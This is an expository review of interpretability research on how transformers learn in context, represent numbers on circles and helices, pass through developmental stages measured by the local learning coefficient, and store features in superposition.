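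where S = XᵀX describes how the inputs vary together. If there is only one input, S is a single number s and M approaches 1/s. With s = 4 and a starting value of 0.1, the next four values are 0.160, 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. The relative error squares at every step, falling from 60% to 36%, 13%, 1.7% and 0.03%. Gradient descent with a fixed step size only multiplies its error by a constant factor each time.

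Fu, Chen and colleagues trained the same 12-layer network as Garg and colleagues, then retrained its output layer to read a prediction from each layer in turn. Each middle layer improved the prediction by about as much as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with the layer's depth. The gap was clearest when the inputs had 100 times more variance in some directions than in others. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps to converge, while the transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations, as it had on evenly spread inputs. A 12-layer network that takes one gradient step per layer could not reach that accuracy.

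This is good evidence against plain gradient descent in deep regression transformers, but weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular. Fu, Chen and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, because another second-order method fitted about as well. They also mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent imitates iterative Newton, and GD++ also corrects for curvature, so the gradient descent and Newton accounts are more alike than they sound.

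Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, doubt that the networks run any regression algorithm. They trained more than 30 small transformers on functions of the form f(x) = ax + b and tested them on steeper lines. Least squares would make no error at any slope, since the data contained no noise. A 12-layer model's mean squared error was near zero when a and b followed the training distribution, which had a standard deviation of 1. The error rose to 1.1 at a standard deviation of 4 and to 73.5 at 10, where always answering zero would have given an error of 199. The models' predictions also stayed within upper and lower limits, often close to the largest and smallest values in training.

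These failures rule out an exact implementation of least squares, but the network could still be using an approximation that works only over the range of numbers it was trained on, which is the range the other studies mostly tested. Either way, the claim that "transformers learn in context by gradient descent" has strong support for one simplified layer and much less for the deeper networks studied on the same task.

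### Looking for gradient descent in language models

Language models can do in-context regression. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave each of 12 models 50 examples as text and asked for the next output. On a problem in which only one of three inputs mattered, Claude 3 Opus, a leading model at the time, had a mean absolute error of 0.14. Linear regression scored 0.12, GPT-4 2.26 and random forests, a standard machine learning method, 5.32. These scores do not reveal a mechanism, because several algorithms would produce similar predictions. The models' own explanations were not reliable evidence of one either, because they sometimes disagreed with the numbers the models gave.

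*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) distinguishes two claims. The first, which the constructions prove, is that some set of transformer weights performs gradient descent on the examples in a prompt. The second is that ordinary training on text produces such weights. The paper's evidence against the second claim comes mainly from LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and some of it is stronger than the rest.

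Regression transformers and language models differ first in their training objective. A regression transformer is trained only on pairs of x and y from one family of functions, always in the same layout, and its loss directly measures in-context learning. A language model is trained on ordinary text, and in-context learning emerges as a by-product. This difference removes the main reason to expect the same mechanism in both, but it is not evidence that language models lack the mechanism.

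Shen and colleagues also argue that LLaMA's weights contain too few zeros to match the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, whose key and query matrices have a few ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. At the size of LLaMA-7B's token vectors, each of these matrices would have 4,096 ones among 67 million entries, making it more than 99.99% zeros. The value matrix would be about 75% zeros. Shen and colleagues counted the near-zero weights in LLaMA and found far fewer. This is weaker evidence against the construction than it seems, because the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. If a model stored x and y along directions that each span many coordinates, instead of in separate coordinates, the same computation would use matrices with hardly any zeros.

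The argument from order is stronger. Full-batch gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order cannot affect the result. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news articles in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied considerably, which means it cannot have been running full-batch gradient descent exactly. The probabilities also varied more than they did after fine-tuning with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, two common training methods that process examples in sequence.

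Defenders can reply that the construction by Akyürek and colleagues takes the examples one at a time, so it allows for some effect of order. They can also reply that regression transformers can be sensitive to order. When Naim and colleagues sorted the x values in their prompts, the error of a 12-layer model on the steepest lines fell from 73.9 to 58.6. So order sensitivity alone does not distinguish language models from the small networks that inspired the claim, at least outside the range of the training data.

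Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with actual gradient descent. They either put up to eight examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples and left the prompt empty, then compared the ten most probable next tokens. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed this list less than switching to fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On the news task, it reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512, while in-context learning achieved accuracy comparable to the 69% with only a few. They suggest that the model may use the examples to recognise a task it already knows instead of learning the task from them.

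The regression studies, however, had proposed that the transformer updates a small implicit model, such as the vector w, that exists only in its activations, rather than fine-tuning the whole model. Shen and colleagues tried to allow for this by fine-tuning just the value matrix of one layer, but this did not match in-context learning either. They acknowledge that they could not search every possible subset of the weights.

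*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction, calling the claim about the whole model the *strong* correspondence. It re-examines the best-known evidence for that claim, a 2023 paper called *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, which found that examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on those examples change a model's activations in similar ways. Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using the same network with random weights as a control. An untrained network cannot learn in context, so its similarity score should be lower.

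One measure compares the direction in which the attention outputs move, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. On this measure, the untrained network scored as high as the trained one or higher on four of five tasks, and nearly all the scores of both were below 0.2. On a second measure, which compares attention patterns, the trained network scored higher on three of the five. Deutch and colleagues also showed that random noise scores 0.25 on the original version of the first measure, because of how that version rescales the vectors.

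Deutch and colleagues also identified a structural problem with the strong correspondence. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, but in gradient descent on the whole model, the update to a layer also depends on all the layers after it. They therefore designed a variant that updates each layer from its own prediction of the next word. It raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 on the first measure and from 0.27 to 0.34 on the second, which is still weak evidence for the correspondence.

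Tests so far have neither confirmed nor ruled out a more modest version of the claim, that on some tasks a language model builds a small implicit model of the examples and improves it layer by layer. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote from the start that they expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

One part of the gradient-descent account, the copying step, has a counterpart in language models. In text, x and y occupy separate tokens, so a model has to bring them together first. In a two-layer regression network trained with separate tokens for x and y, the first layer seemed to copy each y into the token for its x, and the second layer seemed to perform the gradient step. Language models also copy information between tokens using *induction heads*, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieve what came after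 it. An earlier study of language models attributed much of in-context learning to these heads. The copying step therefore has better support in language models than the gradient step that follows it.

### Clock arithmetic

The wave-based strategy that small transformers learn for modular addition works with circles. If numbers wrap around at a total T (12 on a clock), a one-layer network places each number a on a circle, at the angle 2πa/T. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, which the network can do with products of sines and cosines:

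cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Finally, the network picks the answer whose position on the circle is closest to the resulting point. Researchers call this the *Clock* algorithm. Some small transformers also use circles but combine the numbers differently, using the *Pizza* algorithm. So even on one narrow task, a mechanism found in one network may not transfer to another of about the same size.

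### Addition in pretrained language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

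Ordinary addition does not wrap around, so a single circle would not be enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models represent a number a as a *generalised helix*, a combination of nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity is a straight line that tracks the size of the number. The circle with period 10 tracks the number's last digit, and the one with period 2 tracks whether the number is odd or even. Three of the periods were chosen because GPT-J's activations showed strong peaks there, and a period of 100 was added partly because people write numbers in base ten.

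A good fit would show only that the helix is present in the activations. To test whether the model uses it, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with the helix for the right one. If the helix carries the information the model uses, the correct answer's score should rise. They compared this with inserting the complete correct activation and with inserting only its first nine principal components, a general-purpose summary the same size as the helix. The table gives the rise in the correct answer's score at the best layer.

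| Task | Complete activation | Helix | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix did nearly as well as the full activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so having nine adjustable parameters does not by itself explain the result. Erasing the helix from the activations damaged addition about as much as erasing the full activation. For division, multiplication and the equation, the general-purpose summary did better than the helix, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways as well.

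Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token of the prompt. The multilayer perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into a score for each possible answer. Of the 448 attention heads, 17 accounted for 80% of the heads' total effect. The one-layer networks had done the same job using only circles.

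The evidence is strongest at the two ends of this process, where interventions confirm that GPT-J uses helices for the inputs and for the answer. It is weaker for the step that combines the inputs into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark treat the presence of a helix for a + b as compelling evidence that all three models run the Clock algorithm, but a model that looked up the sum in a memorised table could also represent the result as a helix. They mention a competing study which concluded that language models add with a collection of rules of thumb in individual neurons, not with one algorithm.

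*Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, reviews work that adds to the disagreement. In one study, perceptrons estimated the size of the answer from slow waves while attention layers handled remainders with fast ones. In another, models used separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when they read a three-digit number as a single token. These descriptions may be compatible, since a circle with period 10 is a natural way to store a units digit, but nobody has shown that they describe the same mechanism. The paper also reviews a finding that models are more likely to answer correctly when their representation of the answer follows a clean wave more closely.

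### When a peak in the spectrum misleads

The periodic representation itself is widespread. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, examined the vectors that models assign to number tokens before any processing. They used a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a series repeats at each period. Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every system they tested, from GPT-2 to Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3. The same peaks appeared in word vectors that predate transformers and in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text.

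A peak can appear in word counts, which involve no arithmetic, so it is poor evidence that a model has learned arithmetic. Fu, Zhou and colleagues therefore trained linear probes to read the remainder of each number after division by T. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect), probes on a transformer with about 300 million parameters scored 96 for T = 2 and 85 for T = 10. Probes on an LSTM, an older kind of network, trained on the same text did no better than guessing, although the LSTM's peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

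Fu, Zhou and colleagues proved that a peak in the spectrum is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to succeed. A peak depends only on averages, so one appears if the average vector of the numbers ending in 3 differs from the average of those ending in 4. But the individual vectors in each group may be so spread out that the groups overlap, and then no linear probe can separate them.

Fourier peaks helped researchers recognise the circles in networks trained on modular addition. In models trained on text, the peaks give false positives, because training on text produces them whether or not a model can use them. The finding of circles transferred better than this method. Probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were close to perfect in models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. This is evidence about how the models represent numbers, not about how they add them.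 Kantamneni and Tegmark's interventions on addition covered models only up to 8 billion parameters.

### Why one finding may have carried over

Fu, Zhou and colleagues also trained transformers on altered text, and the results may help explain why the circles appear in such different models. When they replaced every number with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers, the peaks remained but the probes did no better than chance. The probes also did worse when each passage was limited to one or two numbers or cut very short. Usable circles therefore come from how numbers occur together and with the surrounding words.

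Training on addition alone can also produce circles if the numbers are long enough to span several tokens. Each token then covers three digits, so the network has to compute sums that wrap around at 1,000, as in clock arithmetic. When every number fits in one token, whether circles appear depends on the training algorithm.

This suggests the hypothesis that a finding transfers when its causes in the small model are also present in the large one. Base-ten numbers have the same regularities in a training set of sums as in web text, and either can lead a network to represent numbers on circles. The gradient step in the regression network had more specific causes. The network was trained only on in-context regression, its input pairs had a fixed layout, and its single linear layer could do no better than a gradient step. Language models share none of these conditions, and the mechanism had already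 changed when researchers added more layers to the regression network.

Two cases cannot establish this, and they differ in other ways that may matter just as much. The best evidence on arithmetic supports a claim about a representation, which is less demanding than a claim about an algorithm. The arithmetic researchers also had a specific shape to look for and could insert it into the model, whereas nobody knows where in a language model an implicit w would be. The tests of gradient descent in LLaMA-7B and the 1.3-billion-parameter model used tasks such as sorting news articles by topic, not regression.

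A fairer test would use the original regression task. Akyürek and colleagues proposed applying their methods to language models, and the text prompts that Vacareanu and colleagues wrote would suit this. One could train probes to read Σ yᵢxᵢ from an open model's activations while it predicts the next number, then alter that sum in the activations and see whether the prediction changes as the formula requires. If it did, the model would be computing at least the quantity that all the proposed algorithms share, and it would then be worth asking whether language models use gradient descent or Newton's method.

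## One complexity measure applied to regression transformers and language models

The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) is a single number that measures a model's complexity. Researchers track it during training to see when something inside the model changes. Unlike researchers who looked for gradient descent in language models, they don't need to know in advance which mechanism they are looking for. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, first posted in 2024, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the LLC of an in-context regression transformer and a small language model.

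### Flat directions in the loss

A model's loss depends on its weights. For a model with two weights, one could draw the loss as the height of a landscape, with a point on the map for each pair of values. The *loss surface* of a real network extends this to one dimension per weight, and training moves the weights downhill on it.

The loss surface is *degenerate* at a point if some small changes to the weights there leave the loss the same or nearly the same. Suppose a model predicts y = abx from two weights, a and b. Doubling a and halving b changes none of its predictions, so the loss is constant along a curve. Flat directions like this cause problems for influence functions, but they are the main object of study in singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. A model with many flat directions is simpler than you would expect from its number of weights.

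The LLC measures degeneracy by volume. Take weights w* at a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of that minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC; c and m are constants that matter less as ε shrinks.

For a model with a single weight w and loss w², the weights with a loss of at most ε lie between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. When ε falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, the first interval shrinks from 0.02 to 0.0002, but the second shrinks only from 0.2 to 0.02. Changing the first loss to 100w² increases its curvature and makes its interval ten times narrower at every ε, but λ remains 1/2, so the LLC does not measure curvature.

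When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, the LLC is the sum of their contributions. A quadratic term adds 1/2, a quartic term adds 1/4 and an unused weight adds nothing. A model with d weights, all quadratic, has an LLC of d/2, so twice the LLC is roughly the number of weights in effective use. Quartic and unused weights both have zero curvature at the minimum, so the Hessian there can't be used to distinguish them.

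### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a space with thousands of dimensions. The usual estimator starts at the trained weights and takes many small steps. Each step combines a push downhill, a pull back towards w* and some random noise. In theory, the procedure visits weights w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²)

Here n is the number of training examples, β sets how strongly the loss confines the sampler, and γ is the strength of the pull. The estimate is

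λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

On a more degenerate surface, the sampler finds more weights with a low loss, so the estimate is lower. Without the pull, the formula is exact for both one-weight examples. The average of w² is 1/(2nβ) and the average of w⁴ is 1/(4nβ), so the formula gives 1/2 and 1/4.

The definition applies only at a minimum, which a network partway through training has not reached. Hoogland and colleagues still used the estimator throughout training. Their results were stable when the pull was strong enough, but it is not yet known why the method works away from a minimum.

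### Five stages in each model

The regression transformer had about 50,000 parameters. The language model had about 3 million, in two attention-only layers. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at many points during training, smoothed the curve and marked a new stage wherever it levelled off. They then searched for changes in behaviour or structure that coincided with these stages, labelled LM1 to LM5 for the language model and LR1 to LR5 for the regression transformer.

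| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses token positions; learns common short sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that attend to the previous token begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form; in-context learning begins |
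| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts about zero, whatever the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns in context |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many rescaling weights fall to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same collapse spreads to earlier layers |
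| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing significant found |

The LLC changes are comparable within a model but not between the two, because the sampler's settings differed.

The checks in the last column did not use the LLC. For LM1, Hoogland and colleagues compared the language model's predictions with the frequencies of token pairs in the text and found the closest match around the end of the stage. For LM2, they set the model's position information to zero, which made no difference before the stage began and did increasing damage afterwards. For LM3 and LM4, they fed the model random token sequences and measured how much each head attended to the previous token, or to an earlier copy of the current one. In the regression model, the average squared prediction reached its minimum of 0.1 just after LR1.

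Eight of the ten stages therefore coincided with a known change, although for LM3 it is unclear why forming new heads would make the model simpler. LR3 and LR4 have a more plausible explanation. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that when the weights that rescale the activations fall to zero, many of the weights after them stop affecting the output.

The matches would be more convincing if the researchers had predicted them. In the language model, they looked for changes after finding the stages, and they had chosen the model's design because earlier work had found induction heads in it. The stages were fairly reproducible. All five regression runs showed the same five stages, and all five language-model runs showed LM1 to LM4, although LM5 split in three of them. In the regression model, Hessian-based measures detected only one of the four boundaries between stages.

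Both models first learned the best prediction that ignores context and only later learned from context, a modest example of a finding that transfers. But the regression model later lost about a third of the complexity it had gained by the end of LR2, while the language model's complexity fell only once, by about 3% of its earlier gain.

### Whether the stages need this theory

One could explain much of this without geometry. A language model cannot learn common three-token sequences until it can tell token order, and it cannot complete an induction circuit without heads that attend to the previous token. If a network learns its components one after another, and some are useless until others are in place, its abilities will improve in S-shaped bursts that look like stages. The stages are also only roughly discrete, since position information became steadily more useful to the language model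 and the induction circuit formed over more than 10,000 steps.

This simpler account predicts the order of the stages well. It explains less well why the LLC falls in three of them, since adding components should make a model more complex. Hoogland and colleagues raise a similar problem for an established theory in which simple linear networks learn increasingly complex approximations of their data. But the typical transitions in their own theory also raise the LLC, and they call a full explanation of the decreases an open problem.

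The practical reason to measure the LLC is that it can reveal changes nobody knew to look for. Hoogland and colleagues expect this to work only for large changes, such as the start of in-context learning. A frontier model may acquire the behaviours that safety researchers care about through many small changes spread across its weights, which could average out to a smooth LLC curve with no plateaus.

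### A transition with two known solutions

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tested the theory on a case where they could write down both the earlier and later solutions. They trained regression transformers with 2.65 million parameters, drawing the hidden weights for each prompt from a fixed list of between 1 and 32,768 vectors or, for one transformer, from an unlimited supply. One good solution is ridge regression, which works for any vector. Another is to memorise the list and average its vectors according to how well each fits the examples, which is more accurate in training but fails on new vectors. With lists of intermediate length, the transformers first approached ridge regression and then moved towards the memorised solution.

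Watanabe's theory offers a reason. Bayesian learning favours the region of weights with the lowest *free energy*, which is approximately

F = nL + λ log n

where L is the loss per example. Take a simple solution with L = 0.30 and λ = 10, and a complex one with L = 0.29 and λ = 50. At 10,000 examples their free energies are about 3,092 and 3,360, which favours the simple one. At 100,000 they are about 30,115 and 29,576, and the complex one wins. Carroll and colleagues proposed that ridge regression is the simple solution and the memorised list the complex one, and their LLC estimates supported this.

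This is better evidence than the stages alone, because the theory specifies which of the two solutions must have the lower LLC. However, the explanation still applies a result about Bayesian learning to gradient descent. *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory*, an online explainer, points out that gradient descent makes only local changes to the weights, so barriers in the loss surface may keep it out of regions that Bayesian learning would reach.

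### From whole models to single heads

A single number for the whole model cannot show where a change happened. Later work therefore introduced *refined* coefficients, which measure only one part of the network, such as an attention head, or use the loss on one kind of text. Hoogland discussed in a podcast interview with Filan (2024), *38.2*, how these coefficients led to the discovery of a new "multigram circuit" in language models.

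*Susceptibilities* give more detail still. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) gives the general definition:

χ = (1/nβ) × the rate at which the average of φ(w) changes with h

The average is over sampled weights, φ is some quantity computed from them, and h controls a change in the data. In a language model, φ can describe one attention head, and the change in the data can be a little extra weight on one token in one context. One can sample weights near w* and check whether φ and the loss on that token vary together, without retraining the model or altering the data. This is similar to an influence function, except that it measures the response of a component instead of a prediction.

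Each token in context then gets a list of numbers, one per head. The 3-million-parameter model in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) has 16 heads. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed such lists for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters, and grouped tokens with similar lists. They found 510 interpretable clusters, such as left brackets in function notation and words that open a sentence.

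Half of the clusters matched a feature from sparse autoencoders. This offers some reassurance about both methods, but neither provides ground truth, and the autoencoders were trained on a different model, Pythia-70M. Gordon and colleagues then found that the clusters remained coherent in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. This suggests that the clusters are not specific to the smallest model, but it does not test whether the method can discover structure that is new in a larger one.

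### Calibrating the estimates in large models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC for larger models in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, using Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) shows continued interest in models of this size. Checking whether an estimate is right is harder than computing it. One estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 hours on a single GPU.

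Exact values of the complexity measure are known for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row and have no nonlinear steps. The smallest example is y = abx. For most other networks, an exact calculation is intractable. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) used deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters to compare the accuracy of five sampling methods on a regression task. The most accurate was a version of the usual sampler that adapts its step size to each weight. Urdshals and colleagues used a sampler of this kind.

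The estimates for the Pythia models are almost certainly too low. They are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, which Urdshals and colleagues call unrealistic. The pull towards w* may be partly responsible. With their settings, nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the formula gives 1/12 for a single weight with loss w² and 0.48 for one with loss 100w². The true coefficient is 1/2 in both cases, so the estimate wrongly depends on curvature.

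The estimate also depends on β. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), a larger nβ reduces bias but makes the estimate noisier, because the sampler moves less. If nβ is too small, the sampler may move into a different valley. The β that theory recommends was too small for stable estimates in the Pythia models. Urdshals and colleagues therefore compare estimates only within one model, with the same settings throughout training.

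As an independent check, they measured how far they could compress each model. They rounded its weights to a limited number of values and found the smallest number that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. A more complex model should need more values. Over selected ranges of training, this number rose almost linearly with the LLC, with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. Other kinds of compression followed the LLC less closely. For instance, when they simplified the weight matrices of the largest model, compressibility levelled off late in training while the LLC kept rising.

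The linear fit is weaker evidence than its R² suggests. Both quantities generally rise during training, so some correlation between them was likely anyway. The fit also cannot detect an error of scale, because an estimator that returned a thousandth of the true coefficient throughout training would have the same R².

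## How superposition changes what a method must recover

Most interpretability methods, unlike the local learning coefficient, try to find a model's features, and how hard that is depends on how the model stores them. If every feature had its own neuron, a researcher could list the features by listing the neurons. In *superposition*, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Reading one feature then picks up part of the others, an error called *interference*. Researchers use the small bottleneck network with five inputs to study this problem, and it shows why methods that work when features don't overlap can fail when they do.

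### The toy model as a regression problem

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to compress a list of n numbers into m numbers and then reconstruct it. Each number stands for a feature. It is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The same table of weights W does both steps:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises a weighted squared error,

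L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

summed over features and inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. Before the ReLU, output i equals

|wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference.

Whether features share a dimension depends mainly on sparsity. Suppose two equally important features must fit into one dimension, and each is active with probability p = 1 − S. Without the bias b, the expected losses are as follows.

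| Use of the single dimension | Expected loss | Loss at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Store one feature, drop the other | p/3 | 0.0167 |
| Store both in opposite directions, no ReLU | 2p/3 | 0.0333 |
| Store both in opposite directions, with ReLU | p²/3 | 0.0008 |

With opposite directions, the compressed number is x₁ − x₂. If only feature 1 is active, the second output is −x₁ before the ReLU, which sets it to zero, the correct value. Errors occur only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Halving how often each feature is active therefore halves the expected error from dropping one feature, but quarters the expected error from having them share a dimension. Sharing loses its advantage when features are active most of the time, and in that case Elhage and colleagues' networks stored only the most important features, one per dimension.

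### Five features in two dimensions, and thousands in 768

With five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, and two dimensions, the best arrangement is a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap (cosine) of 0.309. The others are 144 degrees apart and have an overlap of −0.809. If feature 1 alone is active with value 1, the five sums are

1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309

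The ReLU removes the two negative values. A small negative bias, with slightly longer directions to compensate, reduces the remaining interference.

This works much worse when two features are active. If features 1 and 3 are both 1 and there is no bias, the outputs are 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, 0 and 0, so the largest output belongs to feature 2, which is inactive. Only about 2% of inputs have two or more active features, so this mistake adds little to the training loss.

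In a wide layer, each overlap is smaller but more features interfere at once. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical overlap of 1/√768, or 0.036. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic activations, an average of 34 of the 16,384 features are active at a time. If 34 other features are active with value 1 and their directions are random, their contributions partly cancel, and the typical error in reading a feature is

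√(34/768) ≈ 0.21

Interference of this size, though small next to a signal of 1, causes many false alarms because each feature is rare. With a detection threshold of 0.5, interference alone crosses the threshold on about 0.9% of inputs, while the average feature is active on only 0.2%, so there are about four false alarms for every correct detection. Raising the threshold to 0.75 cuts this to one false alarm for every ten correct detections, but misses about 12% of the true cases.

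### Neurons, probes and ablations

The simplest interpretability method is to look at what makes a single neuron respond. This works when each feature has its own neuron, but in the pentagon, a neuron aligned with feature 1 also responds to the other four features. The axes of the bottleneck have no special meaning in any case, because rotating the compressed numbers and adjusting the weights to match leaves every output unchanged.

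Elhage and colleagues also trained networks that applied a ReLU to the compressed numbers, which rules out such rotations. When features were common, many neurons represented one feature each. As features became rarer, more neurons became *polysemantic*, meaning they responded to several unrelated features. In a related network that computed absolute values, many neurons had one main feature and weaker responses to others. Someone who looked only at the inputs that most strongly activated such a neuron would see just the main feature. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers had reported the same pattern in language models.

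A linear probe can detect a feature better than a single neuron can because it combines all the neurons. This helps explain why Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's classifiers, which were linear probes, detected the known features so well. They probably beat the simple threshold partly because training can tilt a probe off the feature's own direction, away from other features that are often active.

A perfectly accurate probe can still be the wrong direction for an intervention, because the direction that reads a feature can differ from the direction that represents it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes this distinction using "cat" and "happy" as an example. Suppose that a model represents "cat" by (1, 0) and "happy" by (0.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) reads "cat" without interference, because its dot product with the "happy" direction is zero.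 The matching probe for "happy" is (0, 1.25). Adding the "cat" direction to the activations raises the "cat" reading by 1 and leaves "happy" unchanged. Adding the "cat" probe instead raises "cat" by 1.56 and lowers "happy" by 0.94.

Ablation has a similar problem. Suppose someone removes the direction of feature 1 from the pentagon to find out what depends on that feature. When only feature 3 is active, its output falls from 1 to 0.345, while the output for feature 2 rises from 0.309 to 0.559. The network's largest output is now for feature 2 instead of feature 3, even though feature 1 was inactive.

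The small model is harder than a large one in this respect. Removing one direction from 768 takes away an average of only 0.13% of the squared length of each unrelated random direction, but removing many does serious damage. Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition rules out finding a feature, removing its direction and then searching for the next, which one could do without superposition. After 768 independent removals, nothing would be left of the synthetic activations, and more than 15,000 features would still not have been found. Dictionary learning, the approach behind sparse autoencoders, instead tries to find the overlapping directions together.

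### When overlap is useful

The calculations above treat overlap as noise, which is reasonable if features occur independently, but features of real text are correlated. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of bottleneck network on Wikipedia text. They recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, appeared in each chunk of text. Each word was a feature, so they still had ground truth, but the correlations between features came from real text.

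Interference could help in these networks. For example, "December" partly activates the output for "Christmas", which is often correct because the two words tend to appear together. If all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" cancel. Words with related meanings formed clusters when the bottleneck had 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but returned when training penalised large weights. The penalty has this effect because arrangements that exploit correlations can use smaller weights than those that keep every feature distinct.

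This makes ablations harder to interpret. If removing "December" lowers the output for "Christmas", the change may reflect the network's inference from one word to the other, as well as accidental damage. Validating a method on independent features doesn't test whether it can distinguish these two effects.

The arrangement also depends on the width of the bottleneck. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a ring. Networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, those with six to ten stored them as opposite pairs, and those with 12 gave each feature its own dimension. A circle found in a narrow network may therefore not appear in a wider one, even with the same data. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real models, but were much less sure that the geometry would.

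### Features that need more than one direction

In the toy model, activations are sums of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, language models work the same way. The older form of the hypothesis also assumes that each feature needs only one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption.

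Any group of single-direction features spans several dimensions, so a truly multidimensional feature needs a stricter definition. Under one definition, a feature is *irreducible* if no rotation or shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be separate features if they varied independently. A position on a circle cannot be split this way, because knowing one coordinate narrows down the other.

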